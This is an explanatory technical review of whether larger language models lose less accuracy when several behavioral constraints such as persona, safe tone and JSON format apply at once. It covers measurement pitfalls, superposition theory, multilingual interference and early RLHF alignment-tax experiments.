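# Does greater model scale shrink the accuracy cost of satisfying several behavioral constraints together?

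## What the accuracy penalty is and how to measure it

Companies that build products on large language models rarely want only a correct answer. A tutoring service might send a model a math problem and also instruct it to reply as Professor Ada, a patient old schoolteacher, keep the tone safe for children, and put the whole reply in JSON so that other software can read it. These requirements can change how often the model solves the problem, even though the correct solution stays the same. In *SciMIF* (2026), a benchmark of science questions, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B were generally more accurate on the original questions than on the same questions with added requirements.

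Does that loss shrink as models grow, especially when several requirements apply at once? If so, the tutoring service can solve the problem by buying a larger model. Otherwise, it has to reduce the loss another way, for instance by letting the model work out the answer first and format it afterwards.

### Terms and formulas

A behavioral constraint is a requirement on how a model answers (persona, safety style, format, length) that is separate from getting the task right. Adherence is how often the model's answers satisfy the constraint, whether or not they are correct. For example, if the constraint is to answer in JSON, a reply in valid JSON with the wrong number satisfies it, while a reply that gives the right number in plain prose does not.

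Write A(0) for a model's accuracy on a set of questions with no constraint, A(p) for its accuracy on the same questions with a persona, A(f) with a format, and A(pf) with both. Then, in percentage points:

- constraint penalty of the persona = A(0) − A(p)
- constraint penalty of the format = A(0) − A(f)
- joint penalty = A(0) − A(pf)
- interaction term = joint penalty − (persona penalty + format penalty)

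A negative penalty means the constraint improved accuracy. A positive interaction term means the penalty for the constraints together is larger than the sum of their separate penalties. With three constraints, the sum in the last line includes a third penalty, and the interaction term combines all the pairwise and three-way effects.

Scale can mean parameter count or training compute. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, which rises with the number of parameters and the amount of text. A small model can use more compute than a large one if it trains on far more text, so *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) treats parameter count alone as an ambiguous measure of capability. Mixture-of-experts models make it more ambiguous because they use only part of the network for each piece of text. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B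 has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time, fewer than the 4-billion-parameter model in the same family.

A model can be given constraints through prompting or fine-tuning. Prompting adds an instruction to the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In one form of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes answers that the second model scores highly more likely. Researchers call capability lost through either method the "alignment tax" and the constraint penalty of a required output format the "format tax".

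### Points, shares and error ratios

Suppose, as an invented example, that a small and a large model from one family answer the same questions under four conditions.

| Invented figures | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no constraint | 60% | 92% |
| Accuracy, persona only | 56% | 91% |
| Accuracy, format only | 52% | 90% |
| Accuracy, both | 44% | 89% |
| Joint penalty | 16 points | 3 points |
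| Interaction term | 4 points | 0 points |
| Share of unconstrained accuracy lost | 27% | 3% |
| Errors with both ÷ errors with neither | 1.40 | 1.38 |

In the small model, the persona lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and the format by 8, but together they lower it by 16, so the interaction term is 4 points. In the large model, the drops are 1 and 2 points separately and 3 together, so the interaction term is zero. Measured in percentage points, scale nearly eliminates the penalty. Measured in errors, the constraints have about the same effect on both models. Wrong answers per hundred rise from 40 to 56 in the small model and from 8 to 11 in the large one, a factor of about 1.4 in each case. By this measure, the large model is just better at math, and scale gives it no special protection against the constraints. Odds, a third common measure, give an intermediate result, with the constraints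 cutting the odds of a right answer by a factor of 1.91 in the small model and 1.42 in the large one.

The better measure depends on what the reader needs to know. A company that handles a million questions a month should measure the penalty in percentage points, because the constraints would add 160,000 wrong answers a month with the small model and 30,000 with the large one. A researcher who wants to know whether scale reduces interference, beyond making a model better at everything, should look closely at the error ratio.

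The choice of denominator can change how the penalty compares across model sizes. *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each change by the model's baseline accuracy. Its smallest model scored 14.1% on a set of grade-school math problems and its largest 89.6%, so the same 5-point loss would be 35% for the smallest and under 6% for the largest. Dividing by the distance to a perfect score instead makes losses look larger in models with higher baselines. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this for four sizes of Qwen3.5. Each model was given tasks from real chat logs, with and without a role such as "cardiologist", while other instructions about length, keywords and format stayed the same. The study measured adherence to those other instructions rather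 than accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies. The role lowered adherence by 24.5 points in the 4-billion-parameter model and by 28.9 in the 397-billion one. Dividing by the distance to 100% turns these losses into 1.06 and 1.87, which makes a mild worsening with size look steep.

Epidemiologists have faced this ambiguity for decades. In *Interpretation of interaction*, Berrington de González and Cox (2007) discuss a study in which smoking multiplied the risk of lung cancer by 21.7, asbestos exposure by 10.2, and the two together by 43.1. Adding the separate effects predicts 30.9, somewhat less than observed, though the difference was not statistically significant. Multiplying them predicts 221.3, far more than observed. Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if it vanishes under some change of scale, and they warn against removing it by moving to a scale that nobody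 can interpret. No change of scale can remove a reversal of direction, such as a constraint that hurts small models and helps large ones, so a reversal is stronger evidence than a shrinking gap.

### Net losses, gross losses and interactions

A difference in accuracy is a net figure, so it can hide many answers that changed in opposite directions. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six models with publicly available parameters on math, science and logic questions. When the prompt asked for a format, average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 57.3%. About 24% of the answers that had been right in free-form text became wrong, so many others must have gone from wrong to right to keep the average drop that small.

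Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, measure only the accuracy lost when constraints are added. They take tasks that a model solved without constraints, add constraints that its successful answer already met, and record the share it still solves, which they call SustainScore. The design is clever because the added constraints cannot make a task impossible. But selecting only solved tasks means that the score can only go down, and some of those successes were lucky. As a control, they reworded math problems to the same length as the constrained versions without adding constraints. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 92.7% of the problems it had solved before when they were reworded, and 86.5% when they had constraints. The drop from rewording is more than half of the total drop for this model, though Qi and colleagues regard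 it as negligible.

Interaction terms are even easier to misread. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, gave 164 programming problems to five OpenAI models under every combination of three formats, three personas and three levels of urgency. The largest interaction was 12.2 points, for GPT-4o-mini with JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency (they report it as −12.2 because they subtract in the opposite direction). Yet accuracy fell only from 73.8% with no constraints to 73.2% under that combination, a joint penalty of 0.6 points. The interaction is large because each instruction had helped or made little difference on its own. JSON alone raised accuracy to 79.3%, and adding the separate effects gives a prediction of 85.4%. Jadhav and colleagues translate the 12.2 points into about 20 additional failures, but that count is relative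 to the prediction, and the model failed only one more problem than it did with no constraints.

Interactions are also hard to measure precisely, because an interaction between two constraints combines four measured accuracies, each with its own sampling error. With 1,000 separate questions per condition, the 4-point interaction in the invented small model would have a standard error of about 3 points. Most of the studies above use the same questions in every condition, which usually reduces this error, but small benchmarks are still weak evidence for claims about interactions.

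### Tests that are too easy or too hard

Most of the questions are easy for the large model in the invented example, which has 92% accuracy, and it may have enough spare ability that an extra demand does no harm. This is a ceiling effect, in which too few questions are near the limit of the model's ability for a penalty to show. If the same model were tested on competition problems that it solves 60% of the time, a 16-point penalty might well reappear.

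The remedy is to give larger models harder questions, so that all models start from about the same unconstrained accuracy. This somewhat changes what the experiment measures. A fixed set of tasks shows whether constraints reduce accuracy less on a given task when a larger model does it, which matters more to a buyer. Matched tasks show whether larger models lose less accuracy near the limit of their ability, which matters more to anyone who wants to know whether scale removes the interference or only moves it to harder tasks.

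The interaction formula also fails when it predicts an accuracy above 100%. In the experiment by Jadhav and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini had an oddly low baseline of 59.8%, and single instructions raised it by 20 to 30 points each. Adding three such gains to the baseline would exceed 100%, so they left the model out of that analysis.

Floors cause the opposite mistake. A penalty can appear to grow between the smallest model and the next one up because the smallest had no accuracy above chance to lose. Lee and colleagues' smallest model, SmolLM3-3B, scored 22.9% on four-option science questions, where blind guessing gets 25%, and several formats even raised its score. Chen and colleagues found that persona effects on reasoning tests peaked at 7 billion parameters and fell off at 14 billion, which they take as a sign of sturdier reasoning in the larger model. That may be right, but their half-billion-parameter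 model scored only 11.7% on one of those tests and could not have lost more than that, so the floor alone would produce part of this rise and fall.

### Accuracy kept by breaking the constraint

A model that replies in plain prose when the prompt asks for JSON may avoid the accuracy penalty entirely. Penalties are therefore comparable across model sizes only when the models follow the constraint equally often, which they usually don't. When Lee and colleagues requested a format without enforcing it, SmolLM3-3B produced valid output 36% of the time and Qwen3-32B 76% of the time. A raw comparison of two such models could understate how much accuracy the smaller one would lose if it complied.

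For formats, software can force compliance by blocking any token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the required structure. When Lee and colleagues did this, valid output rose from 55.7% to 92.2% on average, while accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 55.7%. In their case, low adherence had hidden little of the accuracy loss, most of which came from the format request itself. Software can't force a persona or a safe tone in this way, so the experimenter has to adjust the prompt or the training until every model reaches the same level of compliance. Canale recommends this approach for safety, with each model brought to a fixed target before measuring the capability lost.

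Scoring only the answers that satisfy the constraint can produce a biased sample, because a model may comply mostly on easy questions.

High adherence doesn't guarantee good answers either. Qi and colleagues asked models to include up to 16 keywords in their math solutions. The models complied over 94% of the time on average, but solved only about 84% of the problems they had solved without the keyword requirement. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters obeyed trivial bans, such as one on commas, in more than 90% of responses on average, but the quality of the compliant responses fell sharply.

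Joint adherence also falls as constraints accumulate, even if they don't interfere with one another. If a model has an independent 90% chance of meeting each of five constraints, it meets all five only 59% of the time. *ComplexIF* (2026) reports that as constraints accumulate, the pass rate per constraint stays roughly flat while the pass rate for whole tasks falls roughly multiplicatively. This decline hurts users, but it is a different quantity from the joint penalty.

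### Scoring errors

Many evaluations use a script to find the model's answer by searching for a fixed pattern. If the script misses a correct answer because of its formatting, the miss looks like a loss of reasoning ability. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end their answers with a line in a fixed format. They compared pattern matching with labels from a language model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. Larger models tended to make fewer formatting errors. On open-ended math, however, pattern matching understated the accuracy of Llama-3 8B by 5.4 points and of Llama-3 70B by 30.4. The 70B model broke the format in over 60% of its math replies, and correct answers missed for that reason account for 29 of the 30.4 points.

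Lee and colleagues encountered a milder version of this problem. Their measured format tax on math fell from 10.1 points to 6.6 when a language model, instead of a script, compared answers with the key, so about a third of the original tax was a scoring artifact.

### Models that differ in more than size

Two models with different parameter counts usually differ in their data and training methods as well. The table of results that Qi and colleagues published makes the danger plain. Within the Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned series, the average SustainScore rises from 64.1% at 1.5 billion parameters to 78.4% at 72 billion. But among models of 32 billion parameters it runs from 64.9% for GLM-Z1 to 82.3% for a distilled DeepSeek model. The spread at one size is wider than the spread across a 48-fold range of sizes. (Even the comparison within Qwen2.5 has a flaw, because each model faces only the tasks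 it solved, and a larger model's list includes harder ones.)

Jadhav and colleagues saw something similar between model generations. Their average interaction term was 7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.2 for the larger GPT-4o. It was slightly below zero for both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, a series that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Lee and colleagues found almost no format tax in three recent commercial models. They don't attribute this to scale, because the developers don't disclose enough to separate the effects of size and training.

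### A better experiment

A cleaner test would use one family of models, trained on the same data with the same recipe, in at least five sizes. It would turn three constraints (persona, safe tone and JSON output) on or off in every combination, which makes eight conditions. A ninth condition would use a longer prompt with no constraints, to detect sensitivity to wording alone. Each model would answer a common set of questions and a set matched to its ability. The experimenters would hold adherence to the constraints at, say, 95% for every size, score each answer's content and not its layout, and report the accuracy penalty both in percentage points and as a ratio of error rates.

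With 1,000 questions per condition, the matched set alone requires 45,000 answers, about twice the 22,140 that Jadhav and colleagues collected. Cost is therefore not much of an obstacle to testing constraints given in prompts. Constraints instilled by training are more expensive to test because each model size needs separate fine-tuning.

None of the experiments above has all of these features, so the evidence comes from several partial sources. One is theory about how extra capacity should help. Some experiments compare model sizes directly, from the first measurements of the alignment tax to recent sweeps within one model family. Others vary training compute or train a model for several objectives at once. Prompting experiments cover formats and personas, mostly one factor at a time. Benchmarks that combine several constraints come closest to the tutoring service's request, but many record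 only whether the model followed the constraints, not whether its answer was right.

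## Theory of why extra capacity should help, and what it cannot fix

Suppose the tutoring service's model solves fewer math problems once it has to speak as Professor Ada, keep a safe tone and write JSON. The drop has three possible causes, and a larger model helps with some more than others.

A small model may lack the capacity to represent the math, the persona, the tone and the syntax at once, because all four share the same limited set of internal numbers and can interfere with each other.

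The targets may also conflict. If a service limits replies to 30 words but requires a full proof that takes 200, no model of any size can do both. Nor can a model answer a chemistry question correctly while obeying a safety rule that forbids stating the answer.

The model may also have too little computation available before it must answer. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token it writes. If the JSON template puts the "answer" field before the "explanation" field, the model has to give a number before writing any working. Larger models usually have more layers and so can do more steps per token, but a long enough problem will still need more steps than that. Putting the answer field last may help more than using a larger model.

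### A penalty with a floor

Researchers call the amount a model can represent or compute its capacity. They often infer it from performance, so it is not the same thing as parameter count. A simple formula separates the part of the penalty that capacity can remove from the part it can't:

T(N) = T∞ + c·N^(−g)

T is the joint penalty in percentage points, and N is the number of parameters in billions. T∞ is the floor, the penalty that would remain in an infinitely large model. The constant c is the removable part of the penalty at 1 billion parameters, and g sets how fast that part shrinks as N grows. The formula's form comes from scaling laws for loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. No theorem guarantees that accuracy penalties follow it, and it must fail for very small models, which have little accuracy to lose.

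In an invented example, the penalty is T = 2 + 10·N^(−0.5), which gives 12 points at 1 billion parameters, 4 at 25 billion and 3 at 100 billion. A researcher who has tested only models of up to 8 billion parameters fits a curve with no floor, 12·N^(−0.37).

| Parameters | True penalty (floor of 2) | Fitted curve (no floor) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 billion | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| 4 billion | 7.0 | 7.2 |
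| 8 billion | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 100 billion | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| 1 trillion | 2.3 | 0.9 |

Up to 8 billion parameters, the curves differ by about 0.2 points, well below the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. With results from small models alone, the researcher couldn't detect the floor and could report in good faith that the penalty is heading for zero.

### Superposition

The best-developed theory of how models run out of capacity concerns features, the properties of a text that a model tracks, such as "this is in French" or "the reply must be JSON". At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token, and the length of that list is the layer's width. Many researchers think that a model stores each feature as a direction in the space these numbers define. A space has only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, but a model can store more features than that by letting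 their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that when the model reads one feature, it also picks up a little of the others.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

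The pentagon shows that interference does little harm unless features appear together. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is on at strength 1, a reading of its neighbor gives 0.31 instead of zero. The network can subtract a small constant to remove that error. But if both neighbors of an absent feature are on, its reading is 0.62, which looks much like the feature being weakly on.

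*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes interference between features in terms of probability. If two independent features each appear in a share p of inputs, interference from one of them alone occurs in proportion to p, and interference from both at once in proportion to p². With p at 1%, both appear in one input in 10,000, so a network can let them overlap with little harm. But a system prompt that sets a persona, a tone and a format activates the features for all three in every request. If few schoolteachers in the training text wrote JSON, the model may have stored the schoolteacher and JSON features with enough overlap to interfere when a tutoring service's prompt asks for both.

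Interference falls as layers get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, found that when a toy network stores all its features with overlap, its loss is inversely proportional to width for a wide range of feature frequencies. This is because the squared overlap between many directions packed into m dimensions averages about 1/m. They also examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap in the output layer roughly followed 1/m, and the loss fitted a constant plus a term proportional to width to the power −0.91.

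Liu and colleagues estimate that parameter count grows as width to the power 2.52 in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla models. Doubling the width therefore takes about 5.7 times the parameters, which suggests a g of about 0.4 for a loss that halves with each doubling of width. This is a slow decline, and it is an estimate for loss, so a penalty in accuracy could shrink faster or slower. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that a match in exponents for the output layer doesn't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

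### Many behaviors stored, several active at once

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a way to estimate how much width a model needs for several constraints together. It considers m features, of which at most k are active in any one input. If a simple weighted sum must recover every feature to within a fixed error, whatever the combination, the necessary width is close to k² log m.

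The k² comes from the worst case, in which the interference a reading picks up from each of the k active features has the same sign. Keeping the total below some error ε then requires each overlap to be below about ε/k. Typical overlaps shrink only with the square root of width, so reducing them by a factor of k takes k² times the width.

The required width depends far more on how many features are active at once than on how many the model stores. Doubling the stored features from one million to two million raises the required width by about 5%, while doubling the active features from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples it. So a model could learn thousands of extra personas with little added width, but each additional requirement in the same prompt would take more width than the last.

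That conclusion depends on the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, considers what width suffices for a given input with high probability. Interference with random signs partly cancels, so the width needs to grow only in proportion to k, and each added requirement needs about the same additional width. In the toy networks of Liu and colleagues, average loss was likewise roughly proportional to the number of active features. Superposition by itself therefore doesn't settle whether several constraints together reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate reductions.

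Storing a feature is also easier than using it. A model might need to act on a combination, such as "the reader is a child AND the question involves chemicals". Shi and colleagues review a proof by Adler and Shavit that compares the two tasks. For a fixed number of active features, the width needed to store yes-or-no features grows with the logarithm of their number, which for a million features is about 20 in base 2. A network of fixed depth and precision that can be set to compute any chosen list of a million such AND combinations needs a width that grows at least with the square root, which is 1,000. (Both figures leave out constants, and a network built for one particular list may need less.)

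Better training can replace some of this width. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the width a single layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of features from a random code. When few features are active, moving the cutoff between "yes" and "no" from the midpoint to its best position reduces the required width by a factor of four. A small model with well-placed cutoffs could therefore match a much wider one without them.

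Liu and colleagues suggest that part of the loss comes from representing features and depends on width, while another part comes from processing them and depends on the number of layers. They expect the processing part to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers seem to have added mostly depth, but they have no formula for that part. A g estimated from smaller models may not hold for models that large.

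### Languages that compete for one model

Machine translation offers a direct test of whether greater size relieves competition for capacity. In *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022) trained translation models with 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters. They compared a model that learned only one language pair with a model of the same size that also learned others. In one setup, the language pair being tested had 15 million sentence pairs, a fifth of the training data. Sharing the model severely hurt translation at 11 and 44 million parameters, did no harm at 176 million and clearly helped at 704 million. Because the effect changed from harm to benefit, the reversal appears whether the difference is measured in points or as a ratio.

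When Shaham and colleagues held the total amount of data fixed, the number of other languages had little effect on interference. Model size, the amount of data for the language pair of interest, and that pair's share of the total data mattered most. Part of the interference came from the training setting that controls how often each language is sampled. Its usual value was too high for the larger models, and lowering it often helped both common and rare languages.

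Later work on multilingual models finds that adding languages usually lowers performance only modestly, but the drop doesn't always vanish. *ATLAS* (2025) estimates an exponent of 0.11 for the effect of adding languages, so doubling their number raises the part of the loss due to limited model size by about 8%. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) reports a much larger drop on the narrower task of correcting informal spelling. With 12 languages, the performance of a fixed-size model fell by about 40%, even though the training data grew with each added language.

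Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, isolated the effect of extra capacity more cleanly. They added experts, the blocks a mixture-of-experts model divides tokens among, while keeping the number of active parameters and the training data per language the same. When the model had to learn 200 languages, its loss on 12 of them rose by 0.080 with one expert, 0.065 with four, 0.032 with 16 and 0.014 with 32. The rise was 83% smaller with 32 experts than with one. In repeat runs at one model size, this reduction ranged from 66% to 84%.

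Restoring average performance can leave some tasks worse off, though. When Dag and colleagues expanded a 50-language model to 200 languages, restoring the average loss on the original 50 took 1.92 times the original compute. At that point, 32 of the 50 were still worse than before, and restoring all 50 took 2.32 times the original compute. A developer who reports only an average penalty over many prompts could miss a persona or format that still does badly.

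*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space in which a model represents text needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. It still measures a decline in performance in practice, and the size of that decline varies with data, compute and the method of evaluation. Much of the decline may therefore come from how training uses the available space.

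Translation is an imperfect analogy for behavioral constraints because a translation model usually writes one language at a time, while the tutoring service requires a persona, a tone and a format in the same sentence. Translation is closer to the easier case, in which features are active at different times. Translation results are good evidence that larger models can learn many behaviors with little loss, but weaker evidence that they can perform several at once.

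### Two kinds of trade-off in image classifiers

Research on adversarial robustness shows why some trade-offs fade with capacity and others don't. A robust classifier keeps giving the right answer when an attacker makes small changes to its input. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict in a fairly simple setting.

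Suppose one clue about an image is right 95% of the time and an attacker can't alter it. Hundreds of faint clues together are right 99% of the time, but the attacker can alter them all slightly. To score above 95% on ordinary images, a classifier has to rely on the faint clues in some cases where the strong clue is wrong, and the attacker can exploit that. This conflict between accuracy and resistance to attack is in the data, so it would remain in a classifier of unlimited size.

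Preetum Nakkiran's *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds with Simplicity* (2019) gives examples in which simple classifiers can be accurate but must give up some accuracy to become robust, while a more complex classifier can be both accurate and robust.

Most format constraints look like Nakkiran's case. JSON can hold any number, so nothing about the syntax rules out a correct answer, and the floor should be near zero if the model has space to reason. Tight length limits and some safety rules can be like the case of Tsipras and colleagues. So can a persona that is supposed to be ignorant of calculus. T∞ therefore belongs to a particular set of constraints and tasks, and there is no reason to expect a single value for "the" alignment tax. (In training for several objectives at once, the conflict also depends on how the rewards vary together.)

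### A limit in the feedback

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues for a floor that lies outside the model. In RLHF, people have to turn what they want into a judgment, and the judgment into a rating. Each step can lose information. Let C be the average number of bits about the desired behavior that get through, and M the number of different behaviors that the feedback has to tell apart. With simple right-or-wrong scoring, Cao's result is that the error rate is at least

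1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

or zero if that is negative. The proof relies on Fano's inequality, a standard result about how often anyone must guess wrong with too little information.

Constraints that force no errors separately can force many when combined. Suppose a persona, a tone and a format each come in 16 versions, so that identifying any one of them takes 4 bits, and the feedback conveys 5 bits. The lower bound on the share of wrong choices is then zero for one constraint, 25% for two, which take 8 bits, and 50% for all three, which take 12. A larger model can't get below the bound, because it holds for every possible way of using the feedback.

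This probably matters little for the tutoring service's JSON, because the prompt can state the format and software can check it. In the proof, each piece of feedback has a newly drawn target, which is why Cao can say that more data doesn't help. But a company usually trains toward one fixed policy, so a thousand ratings can carry far more information about it than one. The argument is more convincing for something like tone, where users want different things and each gives little feedback. Even there, it limits how well a model does what people want, which is closer to adherence than to accuracy on math problems. Cao leaves measuring C to future work.

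### Does the tax disappear after dividing by width?

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, 2026) argues more optimistically that the alignment tax comes from narrow models and vanishes once the analysis accounts for width. It compares the scores of 63 base models, which have had no fine-tuning to follow instructions, on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions. Across eight Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the two scores had a correlation of −0.989, so truthfulness fell as reasoning improved. In many model families, the relation turned positive above a size that varied from 0.12 billion to 7 billion parameters.

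Amin then divided both scores by the model's width. The correlation became +0.963 for Pythia and was also strongly positive in the four other families tested. But this division can produce a positive correlation from almost any scores. In the invented example below, reasoning rises steadily while truthfulness falls, and width has no influence on how the two interact. Relative width is each model's width divided by 512.

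| Invented figures | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | |
| Reasoning score | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | |
| Truthfulness score | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 | −1.00 |
| Reasoning ÷ relative width | 30 | 20 | 12.5 | 7.5 | |
| Truthfulness ÷ relative width | 45 | 20 | 8.8 | 3.8 | +0.98 |

The scores change by a factor of two at most, and width changes by a factor of eight. After the division, both rows mostly show the shrinking of 1/width, so they fall together. Any other quantity that doubles from one model to the next would give the same result. With x and y for the logarithms of the scores and w for the logarithm of width, the covariance after division is

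cov(x, y) − cov(x, w) − cov(y, w) + var(w)

Scores on a bounded test can't vary much, so the last term, which contains only width, tends to dominate the others. Amin acknowledges that a shared denominator that grows can create a spurious positive correlation, so the normalized figures can't show that width removes the tax.

Amin offers a separate test that doesn't use ratios. In Pythia-1B, internal representations of reasoning prompts and truthfulness prompts had a similarity of 0.725, which fell to 0.639 after the output layer. With a wider output layer, the similarity after that layer was 0.805. This is better evidence, but it comes from one model, and 0.805 is higher than the similarity before the output layer, so the wider layer did more than preserve the existing similarity. The test also measures similarity between representations, not accuracy. A convincing test would be to train models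 with equal parameter counts but different widths on the same data and compare their answers.

The reversal in the raw scores deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on the division. But it comes from two separate tests, neither with an added constraint, so it doesn't measure the constraint penalty. Training also seems to matter as much as size. On Amin's internal measure of how well the two abilities agree, Qwen2.5 scored 0.025 at 1.5 billion parameters and Qwen3 scored 0.830 at 1.7 billion. Amin attributes the difference mainly to better data but notes that other parts of the training recipe changed too.

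### What each theory predicts for measured penalties

These predictions assume that models of every size follow the constraints equally often.

| Cause of the penalty | As parameter count grows | When constraints combine | What else should reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little room | Falls toward zero, perhaps with g near 0.4 | Interference adds up on typical inputs and grows faster in the worst case | More experts, better training |
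| Conflicting targets | Levels off at a floor | Can appear only in combination, as with a full proof in 30 words | Relaxing a constraint |
| Too little computation per answer | Falls as layers are added, but returns on longer problems | Grows if the constraints leave fewer tokens for working | Reasoning before formatting |
| Too little feedback | Stays the same | Can jump from zero once the feedback can't identify the combination | Clearer instructions, more ratings |
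| Narrow output layer | Falls with width, even at equal parameter count | No clear prediction | A wider output layer |

Interference lowers accuracy only when it is large enough to change an answer. Suppose a model can tolerate a margin of 3 units of interference on a problem before it makes a mistake. The persona adds 1 unit, the tone 1 and the JSON format 2. Each is harmless alone, but together they add 4 and the model fails. The interaction term is positive even though the interference is only additive. In a larger model with half the interference, the total is 2 and the penalty on this problem disappears. Researchers call this spare margin headroom.

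## Early experiments across model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters

The claim that large models have enough capacity to behave well without losing accuracy goes back to two studies from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave models a long prompt that set a helpful persona. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained the models with RLHF. After these changes, small models in both studies did worse on several tests, while the largest mostly did as well as before or better.

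Both studies used the same seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 400 billion tokens of the same mix of text and had the same width-to-depth ratio, so the comparison is cleaner than one between models from different developers. But the largest model had 4,000 times the parameters of the smallest and also took 4,000 times the training compute, so the results can't show which of the two mattered.

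### A prompt made of 14 conversations

Askell and colleagues wrote a prompt containing 14 invented conversations, totaling 4,600 words, with an assistant who is always polite, helpful and accurate. Because the prompt sets a persona and a tone together, the experiment can measure any loss of accuracy from the two combined, but not how much of it comes from their interaction.

The researchers tested the prompt on HumanEval and an adapted version of QuixBugs, two programming tests in which a model writes Python functions from descriptions. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse at both tests and the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models noticeably better, whether the change is measured in points or as a ratio. The larger models also seem to have followed the persona more closely. When the models were given toxic text to continue, the prompt reduced the toxicity of the continuations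 more in larger models, so the large models didn't keep their accuracy by ignoring the prompt.

Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, gave a different result. The prompt lowered accuracy slightly, and the drop didn't depend significantly on model size.

The wording of the two tasks may explain the difference. Whenever Askell and colleagues added the prompt, they also rephrased the task as a conversation. In the programming version, the user asks for help with a function, and the assistant's reply begins by saying it has tested the function and knows it is correct. Working code is more likely than broken code to follow such a sentence, so a model that can use the hint should improve. In the Lambada version, the user asks for a story and the assistant offers "a draft", which gives no clue to the missing word, so even a model that understands the conversation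 perfectly gains no advantage. Part of the improvement in programming may therefore come from a better-worded request. The experiment changed the wording and the persona together, so it can't separate their effects.

The prompt's length probably isn't the main reason for the drop in accuracy on Lambada, although the prompt took up roughly 6,700 of the 8,192 tokens that the models could read at once. The researchers also tried context distillation, which fine-tunes a model to predict text as if the prompt were there. The distilled models also had a small drop in accuracy on Lambada, even though their input didn't include the prompt's 14 conversations.

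The original Lambada passages are in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, and switching to a tidier version, an arbitrary formatting choice, changed scores much more than the prompt did. Askell and colleagues concluded that the prompt had little effect on the abilities of large models but warned that stronger interventions might still harm them.

### Training models to be helpful and harmless

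RLHF is a stronger intervention. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk with a model and choose between two replies at each step. In some conversations, the crowdworkers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which the researchers treated as the worse reply. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices, then used its scores to train the answering models with RLHF.

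The researchers then tested the answering models on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion, including Lambada. In the zero-shot version, where the model sees only the question, RLHF lowered the average score of small models and raised that of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. In the few-shot version, where the prompt also contains solved examples, the large models scored about the same with and without RLHF. TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, was the exception, with no gain even for large models. Bai and colleagues call the gains an "alignment bonus" and the losses in models below about 10 billion parameters a tax. The nearest sizes they tested were 2.7 and 13 billion, so the change from loss to gain could occur anywhere between those.

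The few-shot result suggests that much of RLHF's zero-shot gain came from a better understanding of what kind of answer the question called for. Solved examples also convey this, and RLHF added little once the raw model had them. Even the zero-shot gain was modest on TruthfulQA, where RLHF closed slightly less than half of the gap between a raw model without examples and one with them.

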